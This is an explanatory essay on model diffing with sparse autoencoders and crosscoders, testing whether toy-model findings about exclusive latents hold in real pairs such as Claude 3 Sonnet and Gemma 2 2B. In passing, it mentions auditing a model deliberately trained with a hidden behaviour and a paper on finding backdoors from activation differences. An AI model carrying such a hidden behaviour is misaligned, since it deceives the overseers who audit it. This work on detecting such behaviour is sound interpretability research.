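# Whether Toy-Model Results on Sparse Autoencoders and Crosscoders Hold in Real Language Models

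## Crosscoders, exclusive latents and synthetic model pairs

Model diffing compares the internal workings of two language models rather than the text they produce. The two are usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into something like a chat assistant. Researchers hope that knowing what changed will let safety auditors spend less time on what did not. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a small neural network that learns a single dictionary of recurring patterns for both models. Researchers then look for dictionary entries that apply to only one model.

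Nobody has a list of the patterns that a real language model contains, so a crosscoder's results on a pair of real models can't be checked against one. Researchers therefore also test crosscoders on synthetic data, whose patterns they chose themselves, and call the generator of this data a toy model. These tests don't by themselves show how far a crosscoder's behaviour on synthetic data predicts its behaviour on real models, which matters because some crosscoder designs rest partly on synthetic evidence.

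Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which the AI company Anthropic published as preliminary work in October 2024. They trace the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, and compare it to the way programmers review a change to software without rereading the whole program.

### Activations, features and superposition

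A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Individual entries usually mean little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the working assumption behind most of this research, that each feature (the text is French, the sentence is a question) is represented by its own direction. Under this assumption, the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength: f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …, with strengths f and directions W.

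A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours spaced evenly round a circle in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red of strength 1/3 lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue lands on the same point, because the green and blue together cancel two-thirds of the red, so nobody can tell the two colours apart from the point alone.

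The ambiguity disappears if no colour may use more than two of the three ingredients, since every point then has exactly one recipe, but the palette no longer includes salmon and white. This restriction is sparsity, and researchers expect language to satisfy something like it because any one token involves only a few of the many things a model can represent.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to run the sum backwards, recovering both the directions and the strengths from activations alone. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each latent i, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder holds one vector dᵢ per latent and adds these up, weighted by the strengths, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

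L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, to which every active latent adds, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. The penalty includes the decoder length because otherwise the network could shrink all the latents' strengths, lengthen its decoder vectors to compensate, and reduce the penalty to almost nothing. In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge instead prevented this by fixing every decoder vector at length one, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture is an AI safety company).

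The L1 penalty also makes an SAE undershoot even when it has the right direction, as a reader worked out in the comments under that report. Suppose a single latent with a decoder of length one has to reproduce the number 2, and λ is 1. A strength of 2 leaves no error and gives a loss of 2. A strength of 1.5 leaves a squared error of 0.25 and gives a total loss of 1.75, which is the minimum. Many newer SAEs and crosscoders drop the penalty and use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of tokens and sets the others to zero.

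### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads from two models and writes to two. A researcher runs the same text through models A and B and collects both activations for each token, xᴬ and xᴮ. The encoder reads the two together and computes one strength per latent. The decoder has two vectors per latent, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, one for rebuilding each model's activation. In the notation of Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later note from Anthropic, the loss comes to:

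L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

again averaged over tokens. Because a latent has only one strength, it counts as "the same" in both models by virtue of firing on the same tokens. Its two decoder vectors can point in quite different directions.

One could replace the sum in the last bracket with the length of the two decoder vectors concatenated, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), which is what an ordinary SAE on the joined activations would use. For a latent with decoder length 1 in A and 0.1 in B, the B vector adds 0.1 to the penalty for firing under the sum, but only about 0.005 under the square root. The sum therefore pushes training to remove a B vector that contributes little to the reconstruction, while the square root barely does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, make the same argument by comparing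 the gradients of the two formulas. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present the sum as a deliberate choice that encourages latents specific to one model.

To find those latents, researchers compare decoder lengths. The relative decoder norm of latent i, taken from A's side, is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 marks a latent that writes almost only to A, a value near 0 one that writes almost only to B, and a value near 0.5 a shared latent. The measure is still in use: Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it this way, and so do Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Minder and colleagues use a close relative. They subtract the base model's length from the chat model's, divide by the larger of the two, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Here are three latents with invented lengths, with A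 as the chat model:

| Latent | Length in A | Length in B | Relative decoder norm | Measure of Minder and colleagues | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.59 | shared |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | exclusive to B |
| T | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | depends on the cut-off |

Latent T is not exclusive by the standard of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who require a relative decoder norm above 0.95 or below 0.05. It does qualify as chat-only under Minder and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, which is on their own scale. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Jiralerspong and Bricken offer a strict definition, under which the decoder vector for the other model must have length exactly zero. They add that latents in ordinary crosscoders almost never meet it, so in practice "exclusive" means "close to one end of the scale".

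Relative decoder norm also ignores direction. If a latent's two decoder vectors have equal norms but point in very different directions, it scores 0.5 like the shared latents, although it may represent a concept that the two models use differently.

### Why a real diff has no answer key

Researchers cannot directly check the latents' labels for a real pair of models, because they have no list of the features each model has. They also do not fully agree on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote their paper with one of them in mind, but said they were not overly attached to it. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that no ground truth exists for their real models and use indirect measures instead.

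Researchers can know the true features in advance by defining them first and generating activations from them. Elhage and colleagues did this to study when superposition arises, and Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did it to test whether an SAE could find features they had planted. To compare two models this way, researchers must also specify which features each model has.

### A synthetic pair by hand

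In this toy example, model A has four features in two dimensions, each represented by a unit vector: French text at (1, 0), computer code at (0, 1), a question at (−0.8, −0.6), and refusal of a request at (0.6, −0.8). Model B has the French, code and question features in the same directions but no refusal feature. As with the colours, at most two of the three shared features can be active on one token.

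Now draw a token on which French has strength 2, refusal has strength 1, and the rest are absent. The activations are

A: 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, −0.8) = (2.6, −0.8)

B: 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0)

Even someone who knew all four directions could not tell from A's activation alone which features produced it, and at what strengths. The point (2.6, −0.8) could be French at 2 plus refusal at 1, or French at about 3.67 plus question at about 1.33. Training on both models together is appealing because B's activation can resolve this ambiguity. Under the two-feature rule, B's activation of (2, 0) can only be French at strength 2. Subtracting that from A's activation leaves (0.6, −0.8), which is refusal at strength 1. A crosscoder, however, starts without the directions and has to find them from many such pairs of activations.

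A perfect crosscoder would have four latents. Three would have decoder vectors of length one in both models, along the French, code and question directions respectively, and so a relative decoder norm of 0.5. The fourth, the refusal latent, would have the decoder vector (0.6, −0.8) for A and a zero vector for B, and so a relative decoder norm of 1. On this token the French latent would fire at 2 and the refusal latent at 1, both reconstructions would be exact, and the penalty would be λ × (2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0)) = 5λ.

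"Perfect" here means faithful to the key, and the crosscoder with the lowest loss need not be perfect in that sense. One reason is the undershoot described above. Another comes from an argument of Minder and colleagues. Replace the French latent with two latents, one that writes (1, 0) to A and nothing to B, and one that does the reverse. Both fire at 2. The reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty for French, since 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 equals 2 × (1 + 1). The L1 loss cannot separate the two solutions, yet anyone reading the second would conclude that A has a French feature of its own and B has another. With the key in hand the mistake is obvious. On a real pair it would look like a finding. (BatchTopK does favour the shared latent here, because it rations the number of active latents and the split version uses up two places where one would do.)

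Published toy models are built the same way, but with far more features and computer-generated directions. Conjecture's generator picked the directions at random from a sphere, made some features more common than others, and made some tend to occur together. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted it to pairs of models. They divided the features into shared, A-only and B-only groups, and applied a random affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift) to B's directions to imitate the mismatch between models of different architectures.

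Researchers can then score the results mechanically. Conjecture matched each true feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, then averaged the similarities. For a pair of models, researchers can also count how many truly exclusive features the crosscoder found and how many latents it wrongly classified as exclusive.

Researchers choose every setting in a generator of synthetic model pairs, including the number of features, how often they occur, how much they overlap, and how many latents the crosscoder gets relative to the number of true features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their own toy models to real networks.

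### Four jobs for a toy result

People cite toy results in support of quite different claims, and a result can bear out one kind of claim while failing at another.

The least demanding use of a toy model is to reproduce an observation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed in real diffs that exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones and that both models have similar numbers of exclusive latents. They built a toy model partly to see which of these patterns it would show. The reproduction succeeds if the same statistic, computed in the same way, has the same shape in the toy model and in the real diff, at generator settings that someone could defend without having seen the real result. The pattern should also appear in more than one real model pair. Otherwise, the toy model may only be matching a quirk of one laboratory's training run.

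Identifying the cause of a pattern takes more evidence than observing it, because quite different generators can produce the same pattern. Suppose the claim is that exclusive latents fire often because the crosscoder has too few latents to represent all the features. In a toy model, a researcher can test this by varying the number of latents or the number of true features. With a real pair of models, a researcher can train crosscoders of several sizes on the same data and see whether the pattern fades as the dictionary grows, but can't vary the number of true features in a finished language model.

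A toy result can also predict the effect of a change in method. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reasoned from their toy result that reserving a small group of latents for shared use, at a reduced penalty, should make the exclusive latents fire less often. Such predictions are the easiest to check because a researcher can make the same change to a real crosscoder and test it without ground truth, provided that the predicted quantity is measurable, as firing frequency is. The prediction succeeds if the quantity changes in the predicted direction relative to an unmodified crosscoder with the same models, data and dictionary size. That would justify using the change but only modestly support the explanation behind it, because the change could work for other reasons.

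Ranking methods matters most to someone choosing a tool, but toy rankings are the hardest result to confirm in real models. On synthetic pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken can rank crosscoder designs by how many of the planted exclusive features each one finds. Nobody can count the true exclusive features found in real models, so a comparison needs a substitute. One option is a score that doesn't require knowing the true features, such as a test of whether a supposedly exclusive latent, carried over to the other model by a separately trained linear map, has the same effect on that model's text. The other is a real model into which researchers have trained a known difference. If the comparison uses the score, agreement between toy and real rankings is informative only to the extent that the score tracks true exclusive features. With just two methods, the rankings would agree by chance half the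 time, so a convincing test needs several methods and more than one real pair.

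## Why exclusive latents fire so often

Exclusive latents in real diffs were observed to have a high density, which means that they are active on a large fraction of tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in a single toy model, which they also used to explain it and to justify a change in method. They attributed the high density to the crosscoder having too few latents. Later diffs of other models provide evidence on whether that explanation is right.

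### The gap in Claude and in the toy model

The real diff compared a base model resembling a smaller version of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, with a "helpful-only" version fine-tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Some had a clear theme, but many looked polysemantic, firing on several unrelated kinds of context. People interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires, so the exclusive latents, which should have shown what fine-tuning changed, were the hardest to interpret.

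Unlike exclusive latents, shared latents whose two decoder vectors point in very different directions tended to fire in specific contexts, often on a single token.

The researchers ran their toy model in two settings:

| Shared features | Exclusive features per model | True features in total | Latents | Latents per true feature | Are exclusive latents denser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 450 | 4,096 | 9.1 | no |
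| 500 | 100 | 700 | 1,024 | 1.5 | yes |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took this to mean that exclusive latents become dense when latents are scarce. They added that latents are always scarce in practice, since even their largest SAEs have far too few to cover everything a real model represents.

Latents are not scarce in that sense in the second setting, which has 1,024 of them for 700 features, enough for every feature to have its own with 324 left over. A crosscoder on a real model is probably undercomplete, with fewer latents than there are true features, and neither toy setting was. The extrapolation may still be right, because a problem that appears at 1.5 latents per feature could easily get worse below one. But if scarcity is the explanation, it is a little odd that the gap appeared when every feature could have had its own latent. Training may leave some latents unused and assign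 several to the same feature, but it would have to waste nearly a third of them before the crosscoder ran short. Counting the dead and duplicate latents would settle this, and is easy to do in a toy model.

The two settings differ in the number of true features as well as the number of latents. A cleaner experiment would hold the features fixed and shrink the dictionary in steps until it has fewer latents than features. Jiralerspong and Bricken later tested toy dictionaries that small, but measured how many exclusive features the dictionaries recovered, not density.

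### Competition for latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the frequent firing of exclusive latents to limited capacity. When latents are scarce, using one for some feature means leaving another feature out. A shared latent adds to the penalty twice, once for each decoder vector, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in two models. If the reduction in error is larger than the added penalty, doubling both doubles the net benefit, so training favours shared features. An exclusive latent can compete only by firing more often or by representing several features at once, and the latter would explain why so many look polysemantic.

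Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model provides some evidence for the premise. They tracked when crosscoders learned each planted feature and found that a standard crosscoder and the two modified designs they tried all learned exclusive features later than shared ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't say how large the density gap should be. Here is a rough estimate, which is not theirs, with invented numbers. Say that each time a latent fires, it reduces the squared error by 1 in every model it writes to and adds 0.2 to the penalty for each. The net benefit is then 0.8 per model per firing. A shared latent that fires on 5 tokens in 10,000 lowers the average loss by

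2 × 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0008

An exclusive latent has to fire on 10 tokens in 10,000 to achieve the same:

1 × 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008

If 0.0008 is the minimum needed to secure a latent, the rarest exclusive latent will be twice as dense as the rarest shared one. The 0.8 appears on both sides and cancels, so the factor is two whatever the gain and the penalty are. If feature frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, the density of the typical surviving latent shifts by the same factor. Selection alone therefore predicts a twofold gap, which is smaller than the tenfold gap in Claude.

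The estimate assumes that shared and exclusive features are equally strong. Squared error grows with the square of strength, so representing a feature half as strong removes a quarter as much error each time it occurs. An exclusive feature that weak would need to occur eight times as often as a shared one, or slightly more with the penalty included. That would nearly account for how often exclusive latents fire in Claude. Weaker exclusive features are also plausible in fine-tuned models, since Kassem and colleagues describe the changes made by narrow fine-tuning (training on one small domain) as small in magnitude as well as rare.

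But limited capacity in the crosscoder doesn't make a weak feature more common. A feature that is both weak and rare gets no latent. Kassem and colleagues describe this problem in narrow fine-tuning, where they found that standard crosscoders consistently missed the features that caused the new behaviour. The capacity argument therefore predicts missing latents as much as dense ones. Missing latents are worse for a safety auditor, because a dense latent at least appears on the list.

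### What merging could add

The remaining candidate explanation is merging, in which one latent fires for several features. Suppose k exclusive features never occur together and each is too rare to get its own latent. A latent that fires for any of them fires k times as often as a latent for just one. But it has only one decoder vector per model, so that vector has to be a compromise between the k features' directions.

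If those directions are at right angles, merging gains nothing. The best compromise is their average direction, which removes only 1/k of the squared error at each firing, ignoring the penalty. With k times as many firings, the total error removed is the same as from representing one feature well.

Merging does help if the directions overlap. Let c be the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for right angles. The compromise then removes a fraction (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of the error at each firing, so the merged latent's total benefit is

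1 + (k − 1)c

times that of a latent for one feature. Now take exclusive features that are each as common as the rarest shared feature with a latent. Each provides half the benefit it needs, so merging has to double it, which happens when (k − 1)c = 1. Five features with a cosine similarity of 0.25 are enough, and so are ten with a cosine similarity of about 0.11. In the second case the merged latent fires ten times as often as the rarest shared latents, which is about the right size for the gap in Claude.

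Merging can therefore account for what selection cannot, provided that the exclusive features resemble one another. They mostly don't in a toy model that picks feature directions at random. Jiralerspong and Bricken use 256 dimensions, where the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.06 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The features a chat assistant gains from fine-tuning, such as declining a request, apologising and asking for clarification, may well overlap more. If so, a random-direction toy model would understate the gap.

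Rare shared features can merge too, so merging widens the gap in firing rates between exclusive and shared latents only if exclusive features merge more. The evidence that they do is an impression that exclusive latents are more polysemantic. In a toy model, one could check this directly by counting how many true features each dense latent responds to.

### The same gap in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues looked for the density gap between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with 73,728 latents. In both, exclusive latents tended to fire more often than shared ones, so the gap also occurs outside Anthropic's models and without the L1 penalty. The BatchTopK evidence is limited, because that crosscoder had only 134 chat-only and 5 base-only latents, compared with 3,176 and 1,437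 in the L1 crosscoder.

The capacity argument needs some adjustment for BatchTopK, which has no penalty to double. A latent takes one of the limited places whether it writes to one model or two. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, beats an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model.

Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones even though BatchTopK should have the opposite effect. BatchTopK ranks latents by their strength multiplied by the sum of their two decoder lengths. If each nonzero decoder vector has length one, an exclusive latent must fire twice as strongly as a shared latent to get the same score, so its weaker firings are more likely to be cut.

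Minder and colleagues also found that many latents the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only represented information that was in the base model too. One of their scores measures how much of a latent's contribution is left over in the base model's reconstruction error, relative to the chat model's. It is near zero if the latent is specific to the chat model. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with firing frequency, so the latents that fired most often generally had the most doubtful labels. They found no such correlation with BatchTopK.

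Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used the L1 penalty throughout, so some of the tenfold gap in Claude may come from common features that both models have but that the crosscoder wrongly assigned to one. Such mislabelling is separate from competition for latents, and it could have produced a gap in their second toy setting even with spare latents. The BatchTopK result suggests that mislabelling doesn't explain the whole gap.

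Real exclusive features may also just be common. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Every conversation contains these markers, and about half of the training text was chat, so a latent that responds to them can fire often whatever the dictionary size. A toy model that gives shared and exclusive features the same frequencies leaves out this cause.

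### Designated shared latents

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved a small group of latents, S, for shared features. These designated shared latents must each use the same decoder vector dᵢ for both models, and they carry a lower penalty than the ordinary latents, F:

L = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_f Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The first sum runs over S and the second over F. Designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents worked well, with λₛ at 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. As written, the formula penalizes a designated latent only 0.05 to 0.1 times as much as an ordinary shared latent, because it counts the common decoder vector once, whereas an ordinary shared latent adds two decoder lengths to the penalty.

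Because the designated latents are penalised so little for firing, they can fire often and absorb much of what the two models have in common. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, the density of the exclusive latents fell to about that of the shared latents. Most exclusive latents were now monosemantic, meaning that each had a single recognisable theme. They related to tool use and chatbot behaviour, which are roughly the differences one would expect between a base model and an assistant. A second pair of models, one of which had been deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, also produced mostly readable exclusive latents.

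So a change suggested by a toy model had the predicted effect on a real one. The match in densities is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues picked the settings that produced it. The improvement in readability is more persuasive because they describe using a different criterion to choose the settings, though they judged readability by inspection.

It is less clear that the change worked for the reason given. In the synthetic pair worked out by hand earlier, the French feature at strength 2 incurred an L1 penalty of 4λ whether the crosscoder used one shared latent or split it into two exclusive ones. A designated shared latent, penalised at a tenth of the usual rate, would incur only 0.2λ. The penalty for the split version would then be twenty times as large, so training should favour the shared latent. Designated latents should therefore remove dense, mislabelled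 exclusive latents even if competition for space did not cause them. Training ordinary crosscoders of several sizes would distinguish the two explanations, because competition should ease as the dictionary grows, whereas the L1 penalty would still be the same for the shared and split versions.

Other researchers have since adapted the idea to BatchTopK. Jiralerspong and Bricken allow more of the designated latents to be active at once. Kassem and colleagues found that designated shared latents did not by themselves make crosscoders work for narrow fine-tuning, but kept a version of them in their own design. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and give this group a larger allowance of active latents than the other 80% combined. A non-shared latent therefore fires, on average, less than a quarter as often as a shared one. Because the design of such a crosscoder sets this density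 gap in advance, a low density for non-shared latents is no longer evidence about the models.

### Training on the difference

A more drastic remedy is to remove what the two models share before training, so that shared features cannot compete for latents. To do this, a difference SAE, which is an ordinary sparse autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct xᴬ − xᴮ, one model's activation minus the other's on the same token. In the synthetic pair worked out by hand, this difference is exactly the refusal feature, because the French feature has the same direction and strength in both models and cancels.

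A shared feature cancels completely only if both models represent it identically. If French had strength 2 in one model and 1.8 in the other, the difference would still contain (0.2, 0), and a latent might form for that. A difference SAE therefore finds whatever changed, including shared features that one model uses slightly more strongly.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes both designs for SmolLM2-360M, a small open model whose activations have 960 entries. The crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers per token as input, and the difference SAE takes 960. This crosscoder also has a simpler penalty, which depends on latent strengths but not on decoder lengths, so a shared latent reduces two errors while adding to the penalty only once. With the invented numbers used above, a shared latent's net benefit per firing would be 1.8, against 0.8 for an exclusive latent, so its advantage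 would grow from 2 to 2.25 times. Networks that are all called crosscoders can therefore differ in how strongly they favour shared latents, depending on details like the penalty.

Dumas and Minder, who led the Gemma work, tried the approach on the same models in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They attributed the high frequencies in their BatchTopK crosscoder to its bias toward shared latents. As alternatives, they trained a difference SAE on the chat activations minus the base activations, and a plain SAE on the chat model alone. Both had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and those latents were easy to interpret and did not fire unusually often.

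This is what the capacity argument predicts. In the chat model's SAE, every latent helps to rebuild only one model, so none gets double credit. The difference SAE's input leaves out most of what the models share. But the test for chat-specific latents also changed. Neither SAE has a pair of decoder lengths to compare, so Dumas and Minder instead measured how well each latent accounts for the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. This test picks out different latents, which could also change their typical frequency. Dumas and Minder mention the frequencies only in passing.

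Researchers took the base model's activations and added what a dictionary had learned about the difference between the base and chat models. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much closer the predictions came to those of the real chat model. The crosscoder's reconstruction of the difference closed about 60% of the gap, and so did the part it failed to reconstruct. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, while the part it missed closed only 30%. When the researchers used only the most chat-specific latents, the crosscoder closed 10–20% of the gap and the difference SAE closed 40–60%.

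The difference SAE had far more of these latents to draw on, so Dumas and Minder repeated the test with one that had only 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 82% of the gap with all of its latents, and 37% or 55% with the specific ones, depending on how strict the cut-off was. This small SAE kept about 100 latents active per token, so its average latent fired on 4.3% of tokens. The crosscoder kept the same number active out of 73,728, so its average was 0.14%. The small SAE's latents were about thirty times as dense because there were fewer of them, and they captured the chat model's behaviour better. Comparing raw densities across dictionaries can therefore mislead, and only a comparison within one dictionary can show whether exclusive latents in particular fire unusually often.

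A reply under the post suggests a way to test the capacity argument more gradually. If e꜀ is the reconstruction error for the chat model and e_b the error for the base model, one could train a crosscoder on

‖e꜀‖² + ‖e_b‖² + 2μ e꜀ · e_b

with μ somewhere between 0 and −1. At 0 this is the reconstruction loss of an ordinary crosscoder. At −1 it equals ‖e꜀ − e_b‖², so only mistakes about the difference count. If competition from shared features makes exclusive latents dense, the density gap should shrink as μ moves towards −1, with the models, the data and the dictionary size all unchanged. Dumas and Minder's team had thought about this loss but had not run the experiment when they replied. Kassem and colleagues later added a related term to their crosscoder, but they evaluated it by whether the latents it found controlled the fine-tuned behaviour.

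### A mixture-of-experts model against a dense one

Every real pair so far consists of a model and its fine-tuned version. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two models trained separately from scratch. One was a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Both had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token, and learned from the same roughly one billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories.

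A standard crosscoder did badly on this pair. It classed many latents as shared although their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues then added designated shared latents, but the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2, which had worked for Claude, led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions. They needed a ratio of about 0.7, and suspect that the lower ratio suits a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are much more alike.

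Their best crosscoder combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones, as exclusive latents did in Claude and Gemma, but those exclusive to the dense model fired less often.

The capacity argument does not predict this split. It treats the two models alike, so both groups of exclusive latents should be denser than the shared latents, or neither should if the designated latents work as intended. One possible reason for the split is that the two sides have different numbers of latents. If the crosscoder needs a similar amount of exclusive activity to reconstruct each model, each of the 910 latents on one side must fire about three and a half times as often as each of the 3,226 on the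 other. That would explain why the two sides differ in density, but not why one has so many more latents.

The result doesn't refute the argument either, because "exclusive" is defined much more loosely here. Chaudhari and colleagues count a latent as exclusive above 0.7 or below 0.3 on the scale of Minder and colleagues. A latent at 0.7 has a decoder vector in one model that is 60% as long as its decoder vector in the other. The figure is 20% at the cut-off that Minder and colleagues used for Gemma and about 5% at the one used for Claude. Many of the 4,136 exclusive latents may therefore contribute substantially in both models, and the argument implies no sharp prediction about those.

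Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has more specialised features and the dense model has broader ones. This is hard to reconcile with the densities, since a specialised feature should fire on fewer tokens. But a latent that fires often could still be specialised if its subject is common, and a third of the training text was code. Reading the text on which the 910 latents fire would show whether they are specialised or polysemantic, but the researchers leave that to future work.

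## Why the two models get similar numbers of exclusive latents

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later consistently found near-identical numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, and described these latents as symmetric. Among the exclusive latents they could interpret, those of the base model and those of the assistant also fired in similar contexts, such as examples of chatbot behaviour.

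If exclusive latents represent features that only one model has, similar numbers mean that fine-tuning destroyed about as many features as it created. Fine-tuning may well destroy some features, since Lindsey and colleagues found base-exclusive latents for conversations between people and assistants that go against how Claude is trained to behave. But there is no obvious reason for it to destroy and create similar numbers of features, let alone in every diff.

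The counts could also be similar because many exclusive latents are mirror latents, which are pairs of latents, one exclusive to each model, that represent the same concept. Each pair adds one to both counts, so the counts would be similar whatever fine-tuning did. An auditor would then misread each pair as one feature lost and another gained, even though both models have the concept.

### A toy model that keeps the true proportions

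The toy model that reproduced the high density of exclusive latents did not give the two models similar numbers of them. Each model's share of the exclusive latents followed its true share of the exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not list the settings behind this result. The two settings they do list gave both models the same number of exclusive features, so equal numbers of exclusive latents there would only have reflected the true proportions.

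This failure shows that the ingredients of that toy model are not enough to produce similar numbers of exclusive latents. One ingredient, competition for latents, shrinks both groups but does not even them out. For example, if model A has 200 exclusive features, model B has 50, and the crosscoder has room for the most common 30% of each group, it learns 60 from A and 15 from B, and the ratio is still four to one.

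The toy model also had the L1 penalty, which is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents that fire together. If training had split 45 shared features in this way, the counts would have been 105 and 60, a ratio of less than two to one. Since the counts followed the true proportions, such splits were probably rare, at least for features that always fire in both models at once. Whatever evens out the numbers in Claude is therefore likely something this toy model left out.

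Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected that the symmetry came from the particulars of their own models or training setup, including the choice of text. They suspected this because of the toy model and because researchers outside Anthropic had looked for symmetry and not found it.

### Lopsided counts in Gemma 2 2B

The outside test came from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and saw the same three groups of latents as Lindsey and colleagues, but the two exclusive groups differed in size by a factor of almost four. The crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained on the same two models, which provide the last two rows below, were lopsided as well:

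| Models | Sparsity method | Latents | Exclusive to base | Exclusive to chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | L1 | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 | about 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 73,728 | 5 | 134 | 27 |

The numbers of exclusive latents in Chaudhari and colleagues' mixture-of-experts and dense models also differed, by a factor of about three and a half. Crosscoders therefore don't find similar numbers of exclusive latents for every pair of models.

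The difference from Claude is harder to explain. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether Gemma or their own setup caused it, because they did not know what text Anthropic had used or whether it had made other adjustments to training. They had also chosen their training settings from experience with SAEs rather than tuning them systematically.

One possible cause of the imbalance is the template tokens that separate the turns of a chat. They are of little use to a base model, so they could easily produce latents exclusive to the chat model. But Kissane and colleagues replaced Gemma's official template, which often broke the base model, with the plain words "User:" and "Assistant:", and still found nearly four times as many exclusive latents for the chat model as for the base model. Gemma therefore has an imbalance even without template tokens, though they may add to it.

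Another possible cause is the size of the activations. Minder and colleagues observed that activations were longer in the chat model, which shifted their whole distribution of relative decoder lengths towards the chat side. Suppose they are 25% longer, and a latent counts as exclusive when one of its decoder vectors is at most a fifth as long as the other. Relative to the size of each model's activations, a chat-only latent's decoder vector can then be up to 25% as long in the base model as in the chat model, while a base-only latent's can be at most 16% as long in the chat model as in the base model. Rescaling both sets of activations to the same average length would remove this bias. But the bias only affects latents near the cut-off, so it is unlikely to account for a ratio of 27.

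The L1 rows of the table also become more balanced as the dictionary grows. Splitting a shared feature takes an extra latent, and a bigger dictionary has more latents to spare, so I would expect this trend if splits produced the symmetry. But I wouldn't put much weight on it, because the three crosscoders also differ in model, text and cut-off. Anyone with the Gemma activations could test the explanation by varying only the dictionary size.

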